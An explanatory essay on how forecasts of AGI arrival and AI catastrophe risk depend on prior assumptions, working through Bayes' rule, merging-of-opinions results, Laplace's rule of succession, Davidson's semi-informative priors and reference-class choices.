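# How much AI timeline and risk forecasts depend on prior assumptions

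## How a forecast combines a starting belief with evidence

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI will be able to do roughly everything people can do with their minds, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters have used surveys, historical analogies, estimates of the brain's computing power and trends in what AI systems can do. All these methods combine data with the forecaster's prior assumptions, in proportions that vary a lot. Some estimates would change a good deal if the data changed, while others would stay nearly the same whatever the data showed, because an assumption had already fixed the answer. Bayes' rule, a short formula from probability theory, helps to tell these two kinds of estimate apart.

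Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Large surveys of AI researchers instead use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that outperform humans at every task. In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

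Forecasts about AI differ widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026 some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, the median forecast on the platform Metaculus was about 2033, and the median forecasts in the latest large survey of researchers were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups of forecasters in 2023, and one put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the other put it at 0.12%.

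Some of the dates differ because people were answering different questions. The 2047 and 2116 dates come from different questions in the same survey, and Metaculus needs concrete criteria to settle its question, which are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both turn out to be right. But Sarma and colleagues also find that much disagreement remains when the definitions match, even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

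### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A prior is the probability that a forecaster gives a claim before taking a given body of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule connects them:

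posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Whether a probability is a prior or a posterior depends on which evidence you mean. Both groups in the 2023 exercise had already seen years of AI research when they gave their numbers, so 20% and 0.12% were posteriors relative to what they had learned by then and priors relative to any later evidence.

Now suppose that a member of each group sees something ten times more probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2100 than if it isn't. The worried forecaster's odds go from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%. The sceptic's odds go from 0.0012 to 0.012, or about 1.2%. If more evidence of the same strength arrives, and each piece is independent of the others under both hypotheses, the ratios multiply:

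| Combined likelihood ratio | Starting at 20% | Starting at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 96% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% |

The worried forecaster's odds are about 208 times the sceptic's in every row, because both forecasters multiply their odds by the same number. The gap between their probabilities, however, starts at 20 percentage points, widens to 70 and then 85, and then narrows. So two people can read the evidence identically, move in the same direction, and still be further apart in percentage points than when they started.

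### Why evidence may barely move a forecast

One reason is an extreme prior. The sceptic in the example gave a fairly strong piece of evidence full weight and still reached only 1.2%. Getting from 0.12% to 20% would take a likelihood ratio of about 208, and it's hard to think of an observation, short of the catastrophe itself, that both sides would agree is 208 times more probable on one view than on the other. No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

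Evidence can also leave a forecast unchanged because it is about equally probable on both views. A likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change any prior. Someone might put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and think it would come from systems far more capable than current ones. That person expects a year without a disaster either way. If such a year has a probability of 99% given a catastrophe by 2100 and 100% given none, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 and the forecast falls from 20% to 19.8%. The same year would be much stronger evidence for someone who thought the danger was already at its height.

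People may also reach different forecasts because they disagree about the likelihoods. Say two people both give AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. An AI company then trains a model with ten times the usual computation and gets a moderate improvement. One of them thinks this result is four times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't, since it shows that adding computation still improves models. The other thinks it is half as probable, since a field close to AGI should get a larger improvement from that much computation. Their forecasts become 50% and 11%. Someone who saw only these numbers would probably guess that the two started from different priors.

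*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates the same point with a chess game. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is. Neither has reasoned badly. Their disagreement comes from a side question, who is playing white, which they could settle by asking.

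Jern and colleagues show that two people who agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis must move in the same direction, whatever their priors on the main claim. So when the same news raises one forecaster's probability and lowers another's, different priors on that claim cannot be the whole explanation. Forecasters who move in the same direction, however, may still be using different likelihood ratios. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that two people's views move apart in opposite directions exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who started with the lower probability and above 1 for the person who started with the higher. This holds for any finite body of evidence, because we can treat all of it as a single observation.

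Two people can also agree on a probability but disagree about how evidence should change it. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart borrow from earlier work, one person gives some event G a probability of 10% and another gives it 90%. Both give a 50% probability to the claim that a fair coin will "match" G, by landing heads if G is true or tails if G is false. After the coin lands heads, the first person's probability for a match falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%.

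Jern and colleagues trace such splits to background beliefs. In their medical example, two doctors see the same high cholesterol result and each becomes surer of a different disease, because the meaning of the result depends on the patient's blood sugar and they have different expectations about that. Their priors differ on blood sugar, so a blood test would resolve the difference, while arguing about the diagnosis would not. For AI forecasts, it matters a lot which background question lies behind a disagreement, because people can measure some of these now and may never be able to measure others.

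### When shared data bring people together

Differences in priors may matter little if forecasters share enough data. The best support for this view is a theorem that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of data, which eventually settles every question they care about, and neither rules out anything that the other thinks possible. Then each should assign probability 1 to their forecasts of everything still to come converging. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

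The condition in brackets, about not ruling things out, is essential. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that it is close to necessary. Nielsen and Stewart point out that rational people need not meet it, so the theorem assumes a fair amount of agreement at the outset. The theorem also establishes only what the two people expect to happen, which is weaker than establishing what will happen. The philosopher Gordon Belot objects to this part in particular. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* summarise his complaint, such theorems require people to be fully confident of an ability they typically lack.

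Even where the theorem applies, it can take a lot of evidence to bring people close to agreement. In an example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, two people forecast flips of a coin of unknown bias. One starts by giving heads a probability of 0.11 and the other 0.89. The gap between their forecasts for the next flip is 7/(n + 9) after n flips, so it starts at 78 percentage points and falls to 70 after one flip, 37 after ten, and about one after 600. Their beliefs about the whole future of the coin converge more slowly. On a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1 for total disagreement, the distance falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. In a further 80 runs, with the bias drawn from the first person's prior, the average distance was still about 0.30 after 2,000 flips, and agreement came slowest for coins that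 landed heads less than 0.4% of the time. If one person is instead certain that the chance of heads is 30% and the other that it is 75%, no number of flips will change either person's mind.

Coin flips are easier to forecast than AI because both people know that each flip is independent and has the same chance of heads, and they can flip as many times as they like. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if it arrives at all, and nobody can rerun the century to see how often AI causes a catastrophe. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the result. Forecasters are in roughly the same position as the two people after the first few flips, with only a modest number of indirect observations, such as test scores and spending figures. They also have no agreed model of how these observations bear on the outcome.

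Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that even slight doubt about what the data mean can lead two people to expect lasting disagreement. They start from a standard model in which everyone knows how signals relate to the truth. For any such model, they can add a vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about that relation that makes both people nearly certain they will always disagree substantially, even with infinite data. In one of their examples, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles in it are impressive, but two thousand would make the president doubt that description of the journal. AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare systems, have a similar problem because a surprisingly high score may come from a very capable system or from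 test questions that leaked into its training data.

The result depends on the form of the doubt. Roughly speaking, people still come to agree if they treat large surprises about the meaning of a signal as extremely improbable. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the uncertainty is small, the two people's beliefs can stay close for long stretches before they separate. Their distinction between agreeing on future signals and agreeing on the underlying state is the part of their work that applies best to AI. Two forecasters could come to predict the same benchmark scores for every year of the next decade and still disagree about whether a system with those scores is close to AGI.

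### Three ways to test a forecast's inputs

If data won't settle a forecast soon, sensitivity analysis can at least show what the forecast depends on. It means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the output changes. The three main kinds can give quite different impressions of the same model. The calculation with the sceptic and the worried forecaster is small enough to try all three on.

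The simplest way to test how much a forecast depends on its inputs is to vary one and hold the rest fixed. With the likelihood ratio fixed at 10, raising the prior from 0.12% to 20% raises the forecast from 1.2% to 71%. With the prior fixed at 1.7%, which is halfway between those two priors on a logarithmic scale of odds, raising the likelihood ratio from 1 to 100 raises the forecast from 1.7% to 63%. This takes little work and shows which inputs would be most worth estimating more precisely. Sarma and colleagues report that in models that estimate AGI's arrival from the brain's computing power, modest changes to the estimates of biological efficiency shift the date by decades. The drawback is that the other inputs stay at their central values, so the test doesn't show what happens when several are wrong at once.

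Varying all the inputs together by random sampling (the Monte Carlo method) deals with that. If we repeatedly draw the prior odds from between the two forecasters' figures and the likelihood ratio from between 1 and 100, each evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median result is about 15%, and 90% of results fall between 0.6% and 84%. That spread may be an honest statement of uncertainty, but it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, which are themselves prior assumptions. If the likelihood ratio runs from 0.1 to 10 instead, the median drops to 1.7%.

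The last kind changes the model's structure. Suppose the evidence is three impressive benchmark results, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the results are independent under both hypotheses, the ratios multiply to 1,000 and the sceptic goes from 0.12% to 55%. If all three reflect one underlying ability, so that the first result made the other two certain, the combined ratio is still 10 and the sceptic reaches only 1.2%. The prior and the three separate ratios are the same in both versions. Randomly sampling those numbers would not reveal the difference, because every draw would assume that the ratios can be multiplied.

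## The rule of succession: turning years without success into a probability

The simplest forecasts of AGI start from the observation that researchers have been trying to build it for decades without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) worked out how much can be inferred from this observation alone. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Since then, this person has heard only how much time, labour and computation went into the field each year, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. The report uses the usual definition of AGI, but also requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work.

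This forecast has so few inputs that we can see exactly how much of the answer comes from the prior. It isn't enough on its own, though, because it ignores everything AI systems can do.

### Laplace's rule

The calculation goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and gave equal weight to every value of p between 0 and 1. This uniform prior is an ignorance prior, meant to express no information.

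For AGI, a trial is a year of research and a success is building AGI. After n failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of failing n times in a row at that value. High values of p lose almost all their weight and low ones keep most of it. The average of p under the new weights is the chance that the next trial succeeds (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

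∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

With s successes in n trials, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to pretending we had already seen one success and one failure before the real trials began.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* derives the rule using billiard balls. One ball rolls onto a table, then n more, and all n stop to the right of the first. Every left-to-right order is equally likely, so the next ball has the same chance of landing in each of the n + 2 gaps around the n + 1 balls already there. Only one gap is to the left of the first ball, so the chance of landing there is 1/(n + 2). Arbital also criticizes Laplace's own example, which gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise. Even in Laplace's day, "the sun always rises" should have seemed more likely than some arbitrary rate of rising, and a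 uniform prior cannot give it that extra weight.

Davidson first applies the rule as it stands. Counting 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing in each of the next 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

The rule gives implausibly high probabilities for the early years. Its uniform prior has an average of one half, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The 20% figure starts from the same optimistic prior, and only the record of failure lowers it. Davidson argues that we had reasons to expect AGI to take a long time even before anyone had tried and failed.

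The early predictions also depend on what counts as a trial. The chance of success within the first ten years is 83% if a trial is two years and 99% if it is a month. The choice matters much less by 2020, when monthly trials still give a 20% chance of success by 2036. But because the rule's predictions for the 1950s and 60s change with the length of a trial, the rule isn't a consistent way to express ignorance about AGI.

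A uniform prior is not the only way to express ignorance. The online discussion *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that equal weight on every probability is not equal weight on every value of the odds, and that it isn't obvious which of the two ignorance calls for. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior meant to avoid this dependence on how we write the quantity down. For a series of trials, it puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, and works like Laplace's rule with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. It still gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 82% in the first ten, but its probability of success by 2036 is about 11%. Two priors that are both meant to contain no information therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly two when applied to the same 64 years.

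### Removing the choice of time unit

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) try to fix the problem of units. In their example, two seismologists study a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gives a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a prior probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

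Sevilla and Erdil drop separate trials and suppose that events arrive at some unknown rate λ per unit of time. They then look for a prior on λ that stays the same when we switch from years to months, and find that it must be proportional to 1/λ. Such a prior has infinite total weight, so it isn't a proper probability distribution. Data can repair this, but only if they include at least one event. For things that have never happened, Sevilla and Erdil instead let the trials in Laplace's rule become infinitely short. After a time T without success, the chance of no success for a further time t is then

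1/(1 + t/T) = T/(T + t)

For AGI in 2020, T is 64 and t is 16, so the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 64/80 and the chance of AGI is 20%, the same as before. The new rule doesn't depend on an arbitrary unit of time, but it is still too optimistic. After one day of AI research, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the second day. Sevilla and Erdil say the rule is a poor guide when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have only watched for a short time.

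The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had earlier reached the same formula by a different argument. Suppose we come across something that has lasted T years so far, at a moment that isn't special in its lifetime. The fraction of its lifetime already past is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will end within the next t years if that fraction is above T/(T + t), which has a probability of t/(T + t). It therefore has an even chance of lasting at least another T years.

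Gott's argument, applied to the period without AGI, gave a median arrival date of 2084 at the end of 2020 and gives 2096 at the end of 2026. The date becomes two years later for every year that passes without AGI, whatever else happens in that year. The assumption that we are observing the period at a random moment is also doubtful here. Far more people now ask when AGI will arrive than did in 1960. If their number keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of the people who ever ask will have asked near the end of the period, and they should expect a shorter wait than Gott's formula gives.

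Davidson is suspicious of this style of reasoning, and gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody would guess that it will stand for just one more month, because we know that most buildings last much longer. Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines* objects that this guess seems wrong only because we know about other buildings. Someone who had never seen a building might guess another month and be wrong, but not unreasonable. I think both points are compatible, and that AGI falls between these cases, because nobody has seen AGI arrive before but we have seen plenty of ambitious research projects.

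### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but makes its assumptions explicit as four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. The other two inputs are the date from which failures start to count and the definition of a trial.

| Input | Value in Laplace's rule | Davidson's preferred values |
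|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/2 | 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956, with some weight on a later start |
| Trial | One calendar year | A mixture of years, research labour and computation |

The range for the first-trial probability comes from comparisons with past technologies and other hard problems. If we write the first-trial probability as 1/N, the number of virtual successes as v and the number of failed trials as n, the expected chance of success on the next trial is

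E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior is the case where N = 2 and v = 0.5.

To choose v, the number of virtual successes, Davidson asks what size of update looks sensible. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 failures cut the annual chance to 1/600. That seems far too much, since 50 failures in a row are not very surprising when the annual chance is 1/100. With 10 virtual successes, 100 failures cut it only to 1/110. That seems too little, since 100 failures in a row would happen only about 37% of the time if the chance stayed at 1/100. One virtual success gives 1/150 after 50 failures and 1/200 after 100.

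The framework also deals with the problem of units, as long as we choose the first-trial probability to match a claim about a fixed period, such as a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years. Switching from years to months then gives twelve times as many trials, but each has a much lower chance of success, and the two changes cancel.

With one virtual success, the chances of failure cancel in a chain, as they did for Laplace's rule, and leave a simple formula:

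P(success in the next m trials) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Before any failures, this gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years of research. Putting in 64 failures and 16 further years reproduces Davidson's published results:

| First-trial probability | Formula | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
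| 1/2 | 16/81 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 16/129 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 16/179 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16/379 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 16/1079 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 16/3079 | 0.52% |

### Why decades of failure reveal so little

Davidson explains the effect of a low first-trial probability with an example about rain. You arrive in an unfamiliar country and see ten dry days. If you initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, your estimate falls to 1/12. If you started at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because you already expected ten dry days.

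The same thing happens with AGI. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the annual chance after 64 years without success is 1/(300 + 64). The 300 comes from judgement and the 64 from history, and both are measured in years of research. If the first-trial probability is Laplace's 1/2, the annual chance is 1/(2 + 64), and nearly all of the denominator comes from history.

A run of 64 failures had a probability of 94% under a first-trial probability of 1/1000, 61% under 1/100 and only 1.5% under Laplace's rule. The likelihood ratio between 1/1000 and Laplace's rule is therefore about 61, which is strong evidence against Laplace's rule as a starting point. The ratio between 1/1000 and 1/100 is only about 1.5. Someone who gave those two values equal weight in 1956 should have given 61% to 1/1000 and 39% to 1/100 by 2020, although the forecasts they imply for 2036 differ by a factor of six.

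The decades of failure to build AGI are good evidence against expecting it within a few years of Dartmouth, but weak evidence that it is still far off. Davidson concludes that the failures alone can't justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. Anyone who assigns a lower probability within this framework must have thought, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

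### How much the other inputs matter

Davidson varied the virtual successes and the start date while holding the first-trial probability fixed. These are some of the resulting chances of AGI by 2036:

| Virtual successes and start date | First-trial probability 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.5, from 1956 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.1, from 1956 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
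| 10, from 1956 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 1, from 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1, from 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Varying the number of virtual successes within Davidson's preferred range of 0.5 to 1 changes the forecast by less than three percentage points, and by less than one if the first-trial probability is 1/300 or lower. Moving the start date to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, also makes little difference. Both inputs affect the forecast by changing the size of the update from failure, which is already small.

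The effect of a much earlier start date depends on how years are weighted. Someone could argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then lowers the forecast to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 amounts to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast returns to between 1% and 7%.

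How much one input matters depends on the values of the others. In a first test, Davidson kept the first-trial probability at Laplace's 1/2 and varied the start date, and the forecast ranged from 7% to 43%. Based on that test alone, the start date would have looked like one of the main things to argue about.

The definition of a trial makes a larger difference. Instead of treating each calendar year as a trial, Davidson treats each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one. If AI research grew at the same pace as a typical field, this would give the same forecast as before. Davidson puts typical growth at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and the growth of AI research at about 11%, based on the number of published papers. The faster growth means more trials per year, which raises the central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%. If typical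 growth is set at 8.6% instead, the forecast rises only to about 5%.

A third version counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far as a trial. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumes that doubling all past research is worth about five doublings of computation, based on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. The forecast is 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. After adding rough comparisons with the brain and evolution, Davidson settles on 15%.

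| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting research or computation thus raises the central forecast two- to fourfold. Some of the inputs behind this increase are things that people can measure, such as the growth in papers and the cost of training runs. Nobody can measure the first-trial probability in the same way, and it still moves the forecast more than anything else. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the framework, likewise picks out the comparisons behind that number and the switch to other kinds of trial as its most important parts. (The guide gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance of AGI by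 2036. The first-trial probability is 1/300.)

### How Davidson reaches 8%

To get an overall forecast, Davidson gives each version of the model an initial weight and then updates the weights on the absence of AGI by 2020, which reduces the weight on versions in which AGI was likely to come sooner. The central case starts with 30% on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, and gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A cautious set of inputs gives 1% for 2036 and an aggressive one gives 18%. Davidson reports choosing the weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% reflects one careful person's judgment of what is plausible.

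If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, raising the first-trial probability can lower the forecast. For example, with a 20% initial probability of impossibility and calendar years as trials, raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%. If AGI were possible and that easy, it would probably have arrived by now, so the decades without success raise the probability of impossibility from 20% to 67%. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

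### Six more years without AGI

Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, the count of failed years rises from 64 to 70. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, this lowers the annual chance of AGI from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of AGI within the next 16 years from 4.22% to 4.16%. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls further, from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because six of the 16 years have passed. Davidson's overall forecast drops from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2025, and the same effect explains much of that drop.

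These six years barely change the forecast because the calculation uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived. The forecast would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020. Counting trials by computation instead of by year doesn't fix this, since every increase in the largest training run that doesn't produce AGI counts as another failure, however capable the resulting system is.

Davidson left this evidence out on purpose and meant the result as a starting point. In 2021 the missing evidence seemed to support a lower chance in the near term, because AI systems were far worse than people at writing novels, running companies and doing scientific research. They have since come much closer on several of these, so the same kind of evidence now supports a higher chance. The framework doesn't determine how far this should move the forecast, so that takes a separate judgement. For example,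 if the progress since 2020 were 20 times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the 2.6% would become 35%.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Some readers reject the idea of trials altogether. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however many of them had worked on it. By the late nineteenth century, after decades of progress with electricity and materials, a practical bulb was close to inevitable. On this view, the chance of success starts near zero and climbs steeply once the prerequisites are in place, so there is no constant chance to estimate and no event that counts as the first trial. Repeated trials are a better description of some shorter periods, such as when Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments without knowing which would work.

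Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic but replies that the result depends mainly on the inputs. We can ignore the trials and treat the framework as a curve that spreads the probability of AGI over the years since 1956. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives in year n, as judged at the start, is roughly (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)². The height of this curve between 2020 and 2036 depends on how hard we thought AGI would be, how much we let failure change our minds and how fast we expect research and computation to grow. Davidson argues that another reasonable curve built on the same beliefs would change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

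Davidson tested this with models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these models, the annual chance of AGI starts near zero and rises for decades, much as the critics say it should. If the chance of AGI in the first hundred years is held at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The more realistic pattern makes AGI slightly more likely in this period because it moves probability out of the early years, which have already passed.

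This answers the complaint about shape, but the test assumes we know only that at least one achievement is still missing. Suppose we knew that three independent achievements were missing and that people had worked on all of them since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous 1/2 as the first-trial probability for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, compared with 20% for one. Davidson's factor of two also fails for anyone with grounds to single out a particular period. The framework can't represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 and probably not before or after. Forecasters who extrapolate from what AI systems can already do often hold such beliefs, and they disagree with Davidson's 8% mostly over whether those beliefs are well grounded.

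## How the choice of comparison class sets the starting number

Davidson chose the first-trial probability, the most important input to the forecast, by comparing AGI with things people had tried to do before. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. AGI belongs to many such classes, because it is a goal of a scientific field, an unsolved problem, a technology that could change most work and, to some people, something like a new species. The cases in these classes have turned out very differently, so the forecast depends on which class we start from.

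### One event, many frequencies

Suppose an 82-year-old is about to have a heart operation. At this hospital, 95% of patients survive it, but the rate is 98% for the surgeon's own patients and 88% for patients over 80. The patient belongs to all three groups, and all three figures could be accurate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which figure to use the reference class problem.

Many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a flaw in frequentism, the view that a probability simply is a frequency within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rival views have their own versions of it. If probability comes from counting equally possible outcomes, we need a way to divide up the outcomes. If it is a tendency of some set-up to produce a result, we have to decide whether the set-up is the hospital, the surgeon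 or this patient's heart. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief, and allowing any beliefs that are consistent with each other, avoids the problem but leaves unclear why such probabilities should guide anyone's decisions.

Hájek's partial solution is to make every probability relative to something. The chance of survival is 98% given the surgeon and 88% given the patient's age, and no further fact determines which number is the real one. But Hájek concedes that we still have to pick a number to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that, in medicine, calling a patient's probability a degree of belief doesn't help much until we know which objective facts should constrain that belief. AI forecasts are degrees of belief about single events, so this problem fully applies to them.

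### Davidson's four classes for AGI

Davidson derives a limit or an estimate for the first-trial probability from each of four reference classes and rates how informative each class is. The forecasts below treat each calendar year as a trial, starting in 1956, and assume one virtual success.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
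| Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.52% to 12% | Most informative |
| Major technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

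The class of scientific goals is based on 11 successes in areas such as physics, medicine and energy, which took a median of 75 years. AGI seems to fit this class, because experts think it is feasible and well-funded organisations are trying to build it. Davidson argues that we should give such a field at least a 3% chance of success within 100 years, which means a first-trial probability of at least 1/3000. A conservative estimate of 25% within 100 years gives 1/300, and an optimistic one of 50% within 50 years gives 1/50.

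These three readings of one class produce forecasts for 2036 that differ by a factor of 24, and the numbers from the other three classes all fall inside that range. Davidson's forecast therefore depends less on the choice of class than on how he reads the one that looks most relevant.

The readings differ so much partly because the list contains only successes. Taken at face value, the list suggests that half of all such projects succeed within 75 years, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 10%. If for every success there was an equally ambitious project that nobody ever finished, only a quarter of the projects succeeded within 75 years, and the forecast drops to 5%. With nine unfinished projects for every success, it drops to 1%. Davidson tries to allow for this bias in his conservative estimate, but without a count of the failures. Historians could produce such a count by listing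 scientists' aims in, say, 1900 and checking what became of each, though they would still have to judge which aims were as ambitious as AGI.

Davidson checks the method against technologies that people are still trying to build. Scientists were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and giving each a high chance of success would predict implausibly many inventions. For example, if ten fields had each already failed for a century, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would imply about half a success between them over the next decade. Davidson expects fewer than that, and so sets 1/100 as the upper limit. The principle seems sound, but Davidson puts little weight on the exact figures because they depend on a guess about how many technologies to expect.

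The limit of 1/130 comes from assuming that history contains two developments as transformative as AGI, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This puts a number on the common complaint that AGI would change too much to be realistic. However, Davidson allows that history may contain no comparable developments.

Mathematical conjectures have the best data of the four. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures had stayed open, without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an open one had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Yet Davidson rates this class the least informative, because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. Conjectures are easy to count because each is a precise statement that someone either has or hasn't proved, which also makes them unlike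 AGI.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from the numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. He settled on 1/300 by weighing the classes informally.

### Past accelerations in economic growth

Some forecasters compare AI with turning points in the history of the world economy, which tends to give earlier and more dramatic forecasts. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of estimated world output into three periods of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry, it is heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years. If the next speed-up is as large as one of the earlier ones, output will double about every two weeks.

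That figure depends on the model. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four growth periods, which fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%). In that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The predicted date of the next speed-up is even less stable. If the industrial period brings as much growth as one of the two before it, the speed-up should have come in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the same growth gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the preferred model to data from before 1900, the date at which industry overtakes farming moved from 2020 to about 2060.

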